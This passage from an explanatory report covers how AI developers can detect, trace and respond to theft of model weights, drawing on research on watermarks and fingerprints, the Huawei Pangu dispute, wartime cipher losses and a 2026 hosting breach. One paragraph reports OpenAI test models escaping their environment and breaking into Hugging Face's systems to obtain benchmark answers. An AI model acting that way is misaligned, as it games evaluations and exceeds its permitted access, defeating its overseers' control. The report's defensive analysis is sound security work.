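An access log records which account read which file, when, from which machine and how much of it. Logs cover the real weights as well as the decoys, but reads of the real weights are harder to interpret because servers read the whole file every time they start. Investigators therefore look for unusual reads, such as by a machine that loaded the weights but never handled a customer request, or by an account whose owner was on holiday. The logs also need to go to a separate system, because an intruder who controls the servers could otherwise erase them.

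An insider with legitimate access can get past both defences. An engineer who loads the model every day knows which file is real and doesn't need to open the decoys, and the engineer's reads look like everyone else's in the log. An outsider who has taken over the engineer's account and read the team's internal documents has much the same advantage. Someone who can carry a storage drive out of the building also avoids the limits on outgoing data, a case that Brown and colleagues leave out of their calculations.

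A developer can make theft harder for an insider by requiring a second person to approve each access to the weights, as Anthropic did in 2025. Investigators can then question the approver, and compare the reason an engineer gave for access with the work the engineer did. This helps less if the approver signs requests without reading them, and not at all if the two are working together. Anthropic designed its measures mainly against non-state attackers, and said it still needed to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

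### Watermarks

The third defence that Brown and colleagues tested helps a developer identify a copy after the theft. They hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model by slightly changing randomly chosen weights. The message can record the time and the server. Much as navies numbered their codebooks, a developer can give each server's copy its own message, so that a recovered copy shows which server it was stolen from.

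Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one AI chip. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples totaling 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. This was a fairly easy test, since some developers adapt existing models with trillions of tokens, and nobody in the experiment tried to remove the watermark. The result also does not show whether the watermark would survive the heavy compression that the same paper warns about.

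A developer can instead train a mark into a model's behaviour. *EverTracer* (2025) tested one such mark on models after pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. Under three of the four pruning methods, the test verified the mark less than 30% of the time. A second measure, of how well the test separated marked models from unmarked ones, stayed above 0.74, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. *EverTracer* treats that as a strong signal, but it is a weak basis for accusing anyone of theft.

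With any type of watermark, the developer may later have to prove that it did not invent the pattern after seeing the suspect's model. To prepare for this, it could give the details to a trusted third party before releasing its own model.

### Comparing two sets of weights

If a suspect has published its weights, or a court orders it to hand them over, the developer can compare them with its own and look for a fingerprint that nobody deliberately added. Training starts from random numbers, and some trace of them remains even after very long training. The weights of two models that started from different random numbers should therefore match no better than chance, however similar the models' abilities.

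A direct comparison of the numbers would be easy to defeat, because a thief can reorder or rotate parts of a model's weights without changing its answers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, designed a test that allows for this:

1. Take each model's embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every word fragment, and keep the fragments that both models use.
2. Find the pairing of columns that makes the two tables match best. This undoes any reordering.
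3. Apply the same pairing to the matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones.
4. Score the similarity of these matrices with a measure that ignores rotation and overall scale, and average the scores across layers.

The test correctly classified all 60 pairs in which one model descended from the other and all 90 unrelated pairs. Among 16 descendants of Meta's Llama 2, the lowest similarity was 96.6%, while no unrelated pair scored above 1.5%. Some descendants in the related pairs had been trained on up to 5.5 trillion more tokens, while others had been pruned or were larger models that reused the original's weights. The margin was narrowest for a one-billion-weight model pruned from one about eight times larger. The test takes less than 30 seconds on a single graphics card.

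The test raised no false alarms in 90 pairs of unrelated models, but by the usual rule of thumb the true rate could still be around 3%, and the pairs came from only 20 models. The choice of test also matters. Zeng and colleagues ran the same pairs through REEF, an earlier test that compares models' internal activity instead of their weights, and some scored above 95%, so a developer relying on REEF could have accused an innocent company.

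Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, calculate how likely a match is to arise by chance. Their test finds the rotation that best carries one embedding table onto the other, and then the reordering of columns closest to that rotation. If the tables have *n* columns and the closeness score is *c*, which cannot exceed *n*, the probability of such a good match between unrelated models is roughly

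*p* ≈ *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! allows for the number of reorderings the test can choose from. To try the method on a drastically changed model, the researchers replaced the embedding table of a small Qwen model from Alibaba with one trained from scratch for a different set of word fragments. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the test found no significant match. After 3.3 billion, it matched 828 of the 896 columns, and at the end of training, after 12 billion, *c* was 325.9 and *p* about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. When the researchers added random noise to two models' embeddings, the models became useless long before the test failed to identify them.

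A probability that small rules out coincidence, but the two models could still innocently share an ancestor, such as a public model that both companies built on.

Zhang and Goldstein also trained four small models, using two random starting points and two sets of data. Models matched if they shared a starting point and not otherwise, whichever data they had learned from. This suggests that a developer's model should match a retrained copy of its stolen weights, but not a separate network that a rival trained by distillation. None of the four models was distilled from another, so the experiment did not test this directly. If the inference holds, the developer could distinguish theft from distillation, which is hard to do from outside. But the test would miss a thief who used the stolen model only to teach a new one.

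Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, seems to be less of a problem. *SELF* (2025) reliably linked a merged Japanese model to the models that went into it. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares how models direct their attention when a prompt contains conflicting information, also gave stable results after merging, fine-tuning and pruning. However, *AttnDiff* used only one pair of models to simulate an opponent who adapts to the test, and it acknowledges that it lacks a full theory of how distillation and other changes alter the fingerprint.

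### Testing a suspect from its answers

A thief who sells access to a stolen model will probably not publish the weights, so the developer can only send prompts and study the outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the same prompts to the suspect, the supposed original and a group of unrelated models. The outputs of any two language models match to some extent, so the unrelated models provide a baseline. If the suspect's outputs match the original's significantly more often than the unrelated models' outputs do, the test flags the suspect as a derivative.

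In two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90% of the derivatives, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model had only 4 billion weights. A developer searching the whole market would probably see a larger share of false alarms, because almost none of the models it checked would be copies. If it screened 1,000 models, one of them stolen, with a test that catches 85% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models, it should expect about ten false alarms and at most one correct match. Such a test is more useful for choosing which models to investigate than for deciding which were stolen.

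Other tests try to extract more information from a suspect model's answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses full access to the original model to prepare prompts that should draw the same characteristic answers from its descendants, even if they have been trained further or stored with less precise numbers. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a list of likely ancestors instead of a yes or no, and guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that the list includes all the true ones. That would suit a developer who suspects that a rival has merged the developer's model with others.

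Tests on a suspect model's answers work best when its operator isn't trying to evade them. *Stemma* (2026), one such test, assumes that the suspect does not detect the test's prompts or change its answers to them, but someone running a stolen model has good reason to do both. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites earlier experiments that found a significant gap in performance between tests on answers and tests on weights.

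Two models can also give similar answers for innocent reasons. Zhang and Goldstein cite evidence that models of different origin often respond almost identically to open-ended prompts. Distillation also produces similar answers, so a developer may not be able to tell from a strong match whether a rival copied the weights or only trained a model on the original's outputs.

Rare knowledge shared by two models can be better evidence of copying than a general resemblance between them. In 2024 the makers of a Chinese model, MiniCPM, accused another project, Llama3-V, of copying it. Zhang and Goldstein report that one test was to give the modern equivalents of ancient Chinese characters inscribed on oracle bones. Few models would have learned these, so a suspect model's ability to identify them would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

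### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei published the 72 billion weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model it said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba lets anyone download that model, so the dispute was about honesty and credit, not a break-in.

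*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple fingerprint. For each layer, it measures the spread of the numbers in each of four attention matrices, using the standard deviation. This gives four curves running from the first layer to the last, which are then correlated with another model's curves. Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper accused Huawei of building Pangu from the smaller Qwen model, and showed that the curves had stayed similar in a documented case where Alibaba built a larger model from a smaller one.

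Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Someone later deleted the analysis from GitHub (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*), but an archived copy survived.

Later research gives the fingerprint mixed support. On a standard benchmark, Zhang and Goldstein found that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that its scores for models trained independently by different companies overlapped considerably with its scores for models of different sizes from the same series. The overlap extended to scores around 0.92, close to Pangu's, though they rescaled their scores, so the two numbers may not be strictly comparable.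 Pairs that shared a base model did score high. The test therefore seems good at identifying descendants but less good at ruling out unrelated models. That may be because it reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per curve, and models of similar design can produce similar curves.

The other evidence was also inconclusive. Huawei's code contained a copyright notice naming the Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Such a notice could be left behind by a company that had copied the weights or by one that had only reused Alibaba's public code. Huawei said it had only reused the code and had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. An anonymous person claiming to work at Huawei alleged that the company had used other firms' models to catch up with rivals, according to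 Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. The main accuser was also hard to assess. According to zhangxinyue, this unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

The correlation was a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove that Huawei had copied Qwen. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models "of unclear origin". An independent examiner could probably have learned more from Huawei's training records, because a company that trains a model from scratch normally saves intermediate versions, going back to the random initial weights. A developer that may need to prove ownership should keep these versions too.

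### Copies that stay private

Fingerprints, watermarks and provenance tests all require access to the suspect model's weights or outputs. A state that runs a stolen model only for its own staff need not expose either. If the developer didn't detect the weights being copied, it would have to rely on a defector, a spy or an intercepted message to learn of the theft.

A tip that weights were copied might come years later and identify only the model and the month of the theft. The developer could check the tip only if it still had that month's access and network logs, so it should keep such logs for as long as the model could be useful to a thief.

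## The first days: suspend, search and fall back on reserves

An owner who discovers a loss has to act before knowing how serious it is. On 6 February 1945, a US Army division found that a truck carrying a SIGABA had vanished from a street in Colmar, in eastern France. The SIGABA was the rotor machine that protected the most important American messages. *The Colmar Incident*, a once-secret history that the US National Security Agency released in 2008, describes the search for the machine and the measures the army took in the meantime.

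### An unguarded truck

German troops had left Colmar only days before the 28th Infantry Division moved in, and were still about four miles to the north. On 5 February part of the division's signal company arrived with the spare cipher equipment, including a SIGABA, in locked safes on a 2½-ton truck. The motor pool section, which should have set up a guarded truck park, had not arrived yet, and the men left the truck unguarded in the street near their billet. Other soldiers from the company went back and forth during the night to run the engine of a radio car across the road, but none noticed anything. By morning the truck was gone. At about 11:15 searchers found its trailer on a dead-end road, with its unclassified load untouched.

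The Allies had used the SIGABA to encipher their plans for the spring offensive and the arrangements for President Roosevelt's journey to Yalta. Many American units in Europe had no other highly secure cipher. By Kerckhoffs's principle, losing the machine alone should not have exposed their messages. But the safes also held rotors and instructions, and headquarters evidently feared that the thief had key lists too. Investigators later found that the crew had left the rotors in the machine, set for a day in early February, although the rules forbade moving a SIGABA with its rotors in place. Whoever opened the right safe would have had a machine almost ready to decipher that day's messages.

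### The order of 6 February

On the day the truck disappeared, headquarters in Paris sent an urgent message to every strategic command in Europe. Headquarters ordered signal officers to immediately stop using certain editions of six cipher systems and warned that the enemy might be reading radio messages encrypted with them. For five of the systems, it withdrew two consecutive editions, probably the current one and the next. Until further notice, commands were to use only secure landlines, couriers and the reserve systems that headquarters had begun to distribute.

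The American army assumed that the Germans had the machine until someone could show otherwise, whereas the German investigators of the Enigma had assumed that their machine was secure until someone could show it was not. The American rule had the advantage that a suspension is easy to reverse. If a patrol had found the truck that afternoon with its safes untouched, the suspension would have caused a day's inconvenience, while continuing to use keys that the Germans held could have revealed the offensive to them.

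Suspending a system is much easier when there is something to fall back on. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an enemy reading an army's messages would do 50 units of harm a day. If switching to couriers and reserve systems does one unit of harm a day through delay and extra effort, suspension is worthwhile whenever the probability of a compromise is above 1/50, or 2%. If the army has no reserves and must stop sending secret messages altogether, which does 20 units of harm a day, the threshold rises to 20/50, or 40%. An owner without reserves can therefore reasonably keep using a system that is quite likely to be compromised.

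Headquarters also listed five numbered networks and three joint British and American systems that were still safe and could be used as before. Without that list, cautious commanders might have stopped using safe systems, and busy ones might have ignored the order.

The order went out before Arlington Hall, the army's cryptologic headquarters in Virginia, knew what was missing. Arlington Hall received a copy for information, but did not learn until 10 February that the loss involved a stolen truck and a SIGABA. By then one reserve system had reached everyone entitled to it, and landlines and couriers were carrying most of the traffic. If Paris had needed approval from Arlington Hall, the suspect keys might have stayed in use for four more days. An AI developer would similarly gain time by letting the staff on duty shut down access to a model without first convincing an executive that it has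 been stolen.

### Six weeks of searching

General Eisenhower gave top priority to recovering the truck. His headquarters organised a search of the whole theatre, and officers led parties through barns, sheds, woods and mountain country. The Sixth Army Group told its troops to check the engine number and contents of every 2½-ton truck. Aircraft and foot patrols kept looking through February and into March. The search took men and equipment from an army preparing to invade Germany.

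The searchers had to pursue two theories. The thief might only have wanted transport, since French soldiers had been stealing American vehicles around Colmar and a similar truck had run through a roadblock at Montbéliard. The inspections turned up six trucks held by the wrong units, which showed how common vehicle theft was. Alternatively, the Germans might have taken the truck for its cipher equipment. They had captured men from the division's signal company before 5 February and could have learned from them that the equipment was coming.

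The Americans asked the French police and military security service for help, describing the truck and the safes but not what was inside. American and British headquarters received more detail. The French could search just as well without knowing that the safes held a SIGABA, and keeping this from them limited what the Germans could learn from a leak.

On 9 March, 31 days after the theft, searchers found the truck in woods near Rambervillers. Somebody had removed its bumpers and painted over its numbers, and the safes were gone. That afternoon a French search party found a small field safe and the upper half of the main safe, with the SIGABA inside, in a mountain stream near Châtenois. The lower half, which held rotors and instructions, was still missing. Searchers dredged the stream and drew up plans to divert it. They recovered the last safe on 20 March, about 100 feet below the bridge.

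### Why the army concluded that nobody had opened the safes

Mud and water had ruined any fingerprints, so the investigators relied on the condition of the safes recovered on 9 March. Nobody had changed their settings, and nobody seemed to have tried to open them. The investigators concluded that there had been no compromise. According to the order of events in *The Colmar Incident*, they reached this conclusion before anyone had found the lower safe. That was premature, because the rotors in it were among the things the Germans would most have wanted.

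The lower safe, once found, supported their conclusion. Silt had clogged its lock so badly that the safe was sent to Paris to be cut open. At least half of the city's Allied intelligence staff watched the first attempt, which stopped after about two inches when the torch ran out of oxygen. When workers finished the job later, they found two 55-pound thermite bombs and blocks of TNT wired to detonators. Cipher crews routinely carried such charges to destroy their equipment in an emergency.

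The evidence about the thief is weaker. No written record identifies him. An intelligence officer recalled in a later interview that two Frenchmen had told the Americans to look in the woods and the river. Under interrogation, the men said that a farmer friend had taken the truck to move his furniture. They never gave his name, so nobody could question him.

The evidence for an ordinary theft is good. A German agent would have had little reason to throw an unopened cipher machine into a stream. The inspection could not completely exclude the possibility that a skilled safebreaker had opened a safe, photographed its contents and closed it again, but decades of later research also favour the army's conclusion. NSA's *A CBI SIGABA Near-Miss* reports that the agency's historians have found no credible evidence that any country broke the SIGABA during the war.

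The army recovered its safes and could see that nobody had opened them, but a developer investigating a suspected theft of weights has only its logs. If those are incomplete, the developer may never be able to rule out theft, so it has to plan for a suspension that could become permanent.

### Losses that crews failed to prevent or report

The explosives in the Colmar safe would have protected the equipment only if someone had been there to set them off. Even a crew that is present may forget to destroy its equipment if it has never rehearsed an emergency. In early May 1944, the staff of an American airstrip near Hengyang, China, heard that Japanese paratroops had landed close by. The code room's staff set out to join Chinese forces across the river, and in the excitement they forgot to destroy the SIGABA machines. One man took a set of rotors, but the crowded boat capsized, he drowned, and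 the rotors were never recovered. The alarm turned out to be premature, and the machines were not captured.

Other American units lost keys and seem not to have reported it. *Concerning Capture of M-209 Key Lists by Germans* is an American compilation of statements by German codebreakers about captured keys for the M-209, a portable cipher machine for units in the field, and about other Allied codes and ciphers. One German said that the Germans had captured a June 1943 key list in Sicily and read the Americans' messages for the whole month. He inferred that nobody had reported the loss. Either the month or the place must be wrong, because the Allies did not land in Sicily until July. But a naval codebreaker told a similar story about a month's traffic at the end of the African campaign. Another man said that an American battalion commander captured at the Nettuno beachhead in Italy was carrying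 all his division's keys.

One of the Germans advised the Americans to tighten their procedure for reporting captured keys. He thought they were laxer than the Germans and called this "a very grave menace" to their security. He was comparing his own army's discipline with an enemy's, and he could have known only about the American failures his side had exploited. According to the same compilation, the Allies handled other cases better. They withdrew an assault code after the Germans captured a copy, and they kept a captured key for another cipher out of use on the Western Front.

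American bomber crews used a code that changed every day at 18:00. When the Germans shot down a bomber at night, they often recovered the code quickly enough to use it against the next morning's operations, so even a prompt report of the loss could come too late. The crew couldn't report it, but bomber command knew which aircraft had failed to return and could have treated every missing bomber as a captured code. An AI developer should likewise treat weights as stolen if an intruder has controlled a machine that held them unencrypted, without waiting for proof of a transfer.

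### The breach at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, the hosting company that disclosed a breach affecting model weights in November 2026, took the opposite approach. It reported what its investigators had found so far and had to expand that account several times. Fireworks runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and holds credentials, datasets and unfinished models for some of them.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs (automated tests of a model) in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored keys and access tokens for other services in these settings. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (prompts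 and the models' answers).

A further intrusion followed on 24 October. Attackers had broken into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. From there they reached Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this within the day and, as of its November update, had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal.

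The table shows how the known damage grew.

| Date in 2026 | What became known |
|---|---|
| 9 October | In its first notice, Fireworks reports access to stored secrets in a few accounts, with no evidence of access to models or datasets. |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells the software company Notion that intruders accessed a small set of its data. Notion finds only synthetic test data in it. |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have reached customer data after all. |
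| 9 November | Fireworks discloses the October 24 intrusion, exposed billing records and, for some accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". |
| Mid-November | The coding company Cursor traces an attack on its users to a key it had issued to Fireworks. |
| 17 November | Notion reports that the exposed data also included keys to other companies' services. |

Fireworks first said publicly that someone had reached model weights 34 days after the first intrusion was discovered. Sources disagree about which intrusion exposed the weights, so it is unclear whether the company's first notice was wrong from the start or became out of date. The Bloomberg article attributes the exposure of the incomplete models to the early October intrusion. If so, the notice was wrong on the day it appeared, though Fireworks may have had no evidence of the exposure at the time. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats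 beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, attributes it to the intrusion of 24 October, in which case the notice was correct for about two weeks.

A finding of "no evidence of access" depends on how much investigators have checked as well as on what the intruder did. On the third day, they may have examined only a fraction of the logs. A customer who takes the phrase as an assurance may keep using a stolen credential. Fireworks could also have said which systems it had checked and advised customers to treat the rest as exposed.

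Fireworks cancelled and replaced credentials, removed excessive permissions, isolated affected systems and preserved its logs. For some services, it also stopped customers from uploading or downloading datasets themselves, and it moved certain training jobs to a separate environment. As the army had done with its unaffected networks, Fireworks told customers which training tools they could keep using.

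### How the damage reached customers

The ride-hailing company Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks and put drivers' licence records in it. On 7 October, a day after Fireworks began containing the intrusion into its own systems, an intruder used valid Fireworks credentials to read the records without triggering Uber's alerts. Fireworks notified Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connections. *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the cause only as compromised credentials at a service provider. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) names Fireworks and reports that over 149,000 people were affected.

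Fireworks could change its own passwords at once, but a supplier often needs its customer's help to close off a system the customer runs. Two days passed between the theft of the licence records and the call to Uber. A breached company should make such a call one of its first steps, well before any legal notice is due.

Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of old records from Cursor's coding assistant, and the intruder obtained that key. It allowed only reading, but some of the records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, and the intruder used these to enter several of Cursor's internal services. One of the credentials gave access to the cache from which Cursor distributes extensions, the add-on programs for its code editor.

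On 29 October the intruder put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache, where they stayed for about 11 hours. The copies tried to install a back door on users' computers. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received an altered copy (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). Errors in the malicious code and a lack of administrator rights on most machines limited the harm. Anthropic's own systems and its genuine extension were unaffected.

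Cursor said the initial exposure involved the records of fewer than 0.05% of users and the credentials of fewer than 0.01% of customers, according to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026). These percentages understated the danger, because a single credential was enough to reach thousands of people with no connection to the original records.

Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October listed one malicious version of the extension, and Cursor later added another. The company took its extension marketplace offline and had the attacker's server shut down. Later it moved its AI traffic away from Fireworks, cancelled the key, rebuilt the marketplace and redeployed its production systems. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the back door, so users who had received it had to take further steps.

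Notion acted before it knew it had lost anything important. On 3 November, believing the intruders had reached only test data, it disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and the next day it deleted its data there. This was close to the Colmar rule. It protected Notion against any further intrusion at Fireworks, but it could not help with chat transcripts the intruders already had. Deleting data can also destroy the only record of what an intruder could have taken. Notion avoided that problem because Fireworks gave it the affected dataset on 8 November.

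Notion had not expected Fireworks to have those transcripts. Cornelißen reports that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some. Fireworks said it had no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its inference service. Both accounts could be true if the transcripts came from a separate store used for Notion's analysis jobs. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Notion Breach Fallout* that keys to third-party services were later found, so Notion's customers had more credentials to replace.

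David cautions that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused the losses at all three companies, and that Fireworks has not explained how the intruder first obtained its credentials. Still, the timing and the companies' accounts make a connection likely.

Much of the difference in speed between the Colmar and Fireworks responses came from knowing what had been taken. The signal company had packed the safes, so headquarters could list the exposed editions within hours. Fireworks had thousands of customers who stored their own secrets in its systems, and the intruder left the originals in place, so nothing was visibly missing and it would be unfair to expect the same speed. But a developer can keep a current list of where copies of its weights are, which machines can decrypt them, and which credentials each of those machines holds. With that list, it could suspend everything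 within an intruder's reach on the first day and restore the parts it later found to be clean.

### The forensic work that hosted models refused

Hugging Face, a library of downloadable models, suffered an intrusion in July 2026 and needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out which credentials the intruder had touched. It first sent the log to leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of genuine attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

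Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days. The attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need it.

The intruder was a group of models that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work, but by then Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction with other tools. A company that wants to rely on a hosted model in an emergency should arrange such access in advance.

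A frontier developer can turn off the filters on its own models, so it is less likely to be locked out. But it may have to shut down the servers those models run on, or may not trust them while an intruder could still be inside. It could keep a working copy on separate hardware, but it would then have one more copy of valuable weights to protect. Keeping a capable downloadable model instead would avoid that risk, since anyone can already get its weights.

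### An order of first actions

These cases suggest a sequence of steps for a developer that suspects someone has copied its weights. No developer has publicly tried this sequence after the theft of a flagship model, and some steps will overlap.

A developer can suspend these within hours:

1. **Outgoing transfers of weights.** Block all of them, including approved exceptions to the cap on outgoing data. Copying a large model can take days, so the thief may not have finished.
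2. **Deletion of logs.** Stop any automatic deletion and copy the logs to a system the intruder cannot reach, before shutting down or rebuilding the machines that hold them.
3. **Credentials.** Cancel those the intruder used, then any others stored where the intruder could have read them. Call the customers and suppliers who issued some of them and ask them to do the same.
4. **Access to the model by staff and partners.** OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and barred its researchers from using it. Tell everyone which systems they may still use.

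Suspending these is practical only with reserves prepared beforehand:

5. **Internal messages.** An intruder may be reading the company's email and chat. The response team needs telephones and accounts that do not depend on the company's network.
6. **Service to customers.** The developer needs clean servers or another host, with separate credentials, before it can shut down suspect machines without cutting off everyone who relies on the model.
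7. **The usual tools for investigation.** Keep a vetted model on separate hardware, and rehearse the analysis with it.

The developer cannot suspend these:

8. **The thief's copy of the weights.** Assume that it is complete and that it works until there is good evidence to the contrary.
9. **Data the thief already has.** The people it concerns can replace any passwords or keys in it, but they need to know which ones.
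10. **Malicious software on other people's machines.** Withdrawing the download prevents new infections. The owner of each infected machine still has to remove the back door.

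## Working out what the thief has gained

A damage assessment is a formal estimate of what an adversary gained from a compromise. The assessors list everything the thief could have reached, assume the thief will make full use of it, and remove an item only when evidence justifies it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, used this method after North Korea captured the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* on 23 January 1968.

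### The Pueblo's inventory

Before the ship sailed, the US Navy's command in Japan had told the Pueblo's crew to leave some of its cipher material behind. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) lists what was still aboard: ten cipher machines of four types, repair kits, seven maintenance manuals, printed keys for January to March 1968, and eleven general publications on how the United States protected its codes.

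The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy all this. They attacked the machines with hammers and a fire axe, but left the broken parts on the deck and threw only a few circuit boards overboard. One crewman thought the North Koreans could repair all but one component of a KW-7, a teleprinter cipher machine used throughout the navy. The crew had destroyed some of the keys but could not say which, so the assessors presumed that North Korea had all of them.

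The assessors then narrowed the list. The February and March keys exposed no messages, because the navy replaced them before anyone used them. Old tactical codes mattered little, since they only had to protect a message for a very short time. The January keys exposed everything that any ship or station had sent with them up to 24 January, when the navy stopped using them. But those keys added little to what the North Koreans could learn about the ship's main intelligence broadcast, because the crew had kept the deciphered messages on board and the North Koreans presumably had those too.

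Some of the evidence made the list longer. Navy rules required ships to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month, so in January 1968 officials presumed that the keys for November and December were gone, but they were still aboard. The navy had mailed the ship a list of keys to destroy, but the Post Office had returned it as undeliverable. NSA learned of the mistake only when it debriefed the crew, whom North Korea had held for eleven months. According to NSA's final assessment, *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (1969), much of the recorded broadcast traffic no longer existed by then, so nobody could work out which messages the old keys had exposed.

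An AI developer would make the same mistake if it listed the files it should have under its retention policy without checking its disks. Fireworks AI, for example, still held Notion data that it had promised not to keep. Versions of a model saved during training are also likely to remain on disk, because engineers may forget to delete them.

The cipher machines were only part of the Pueblo's cargo. According to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), one NSA assessment found that North Korea had obtained up to 80% of the 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment aboard. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a separate study of the 7,000 to 8,000 messages the ship had received, which found that their loss was a major compromise of intelligence sources and methods in Southeast Asia. The messages did immediate harm because anyone could read them, whereas the machines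 were useless without the keys.

### A captured machine and a supply of keys

In its final report, NSA rated the threat to future American messages from the loss of the machines as "zero", because it had designed them on Kerckhoffs's principle. Under interrogation, the crew's technicians had saved the North Koreans an estimated three to six months of analysis, but had told them nothing they would not eventually have learned from the machines and manuals.

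The same report warned that knowledge of the machines would "greatly facilitate exploitation" of any keys the enemy got by spying. The enemy would also need recordings of the enciphered messages with accurate timings. The February version had called it unlikely but possible that the enemy would get the keys.

John Walker, a warrant officer at the US Navy's submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts how he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 with the next month's settings for the KL-47, a rotor cipher machine. Early in January 1968 he delivered a list of keys for another cipher machine, the KW-7, and later that month North Korea captured two KW-7s on the USS Pueblo. Within two days of the capture, a North Korean aircraft flew nearly 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from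 the ship, to Moscow.

According to an internal NSA history, released through the US declassification appeals panel ISCAP, Walker supplied mainly used keys. Navy rules gave him 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired, and he copied it first. Every few months he left the copies for a Soviet agent to collect. The Soviets then presumably used a captured KW-7 cipher machine, at a research centre south of Moscow, to read messages they had recorded. NSA had no direct evidence of this but considered the indirect evidence ample. Walker's first contact was probably in October 1967, the date given by him and two of the KGB officers involved, although the NSA history puts it in January 1968.

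To read a message, the Soviets needed a machine, the right key and a recording. They were already recording American traffic on a massive scale, and they got the machine from the Pueblo and the keys from Walker. NSA could tolerate the loss of the machine because it thought the enemy had no keys, but Walker was already supplying them. Walker said that the navy guarded old keys much less carefully than current ones, which would have made some sense if the enemy had not had a machine to use them in.

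A small chance that an enemy also has the keys can greatly increase the expected harm from losing a cipher machine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there was a 2% chance that the Soviet Union had a source of keys, and that several years of reading the navy's messages would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from losing the KW-7 was then 20 units, which might have justified replacing it sooner. Station HYPO reports that NSA decided against replacing the machine because so many military units depended on it. NSA issued a modified version and relied on daily key changes, and Walker sold the Soviets the new manual.

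New machines might not have stopped Walker. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith 1997) points out that he and his accomplice Jerry Whitworth worked inside naval communications and would have passed on any change. Smith, a US Navy captain, thought NSA, like the German navy's communications service, may have been biased against suspecting its own systems. But NSA did learn that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with twenty officers working on North Americans alone. An NSA committee concluded that keys were highly vulnerable, though it knew nothing of Walker.

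An assessment after a theft of weights should include what the thief may have obtained elsewhere. For example, an intruder might copy an encrypted backup of a model, which is unusable without the decryption key. If one team closes that case as harmless and another investigates the theft of the key a year later, neither may realise that someone now has the model. The developer should record both kinds of loss in one register and keep the stolen backup listed there for as long as the model is worth having.

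### What investigators could establish about Walker

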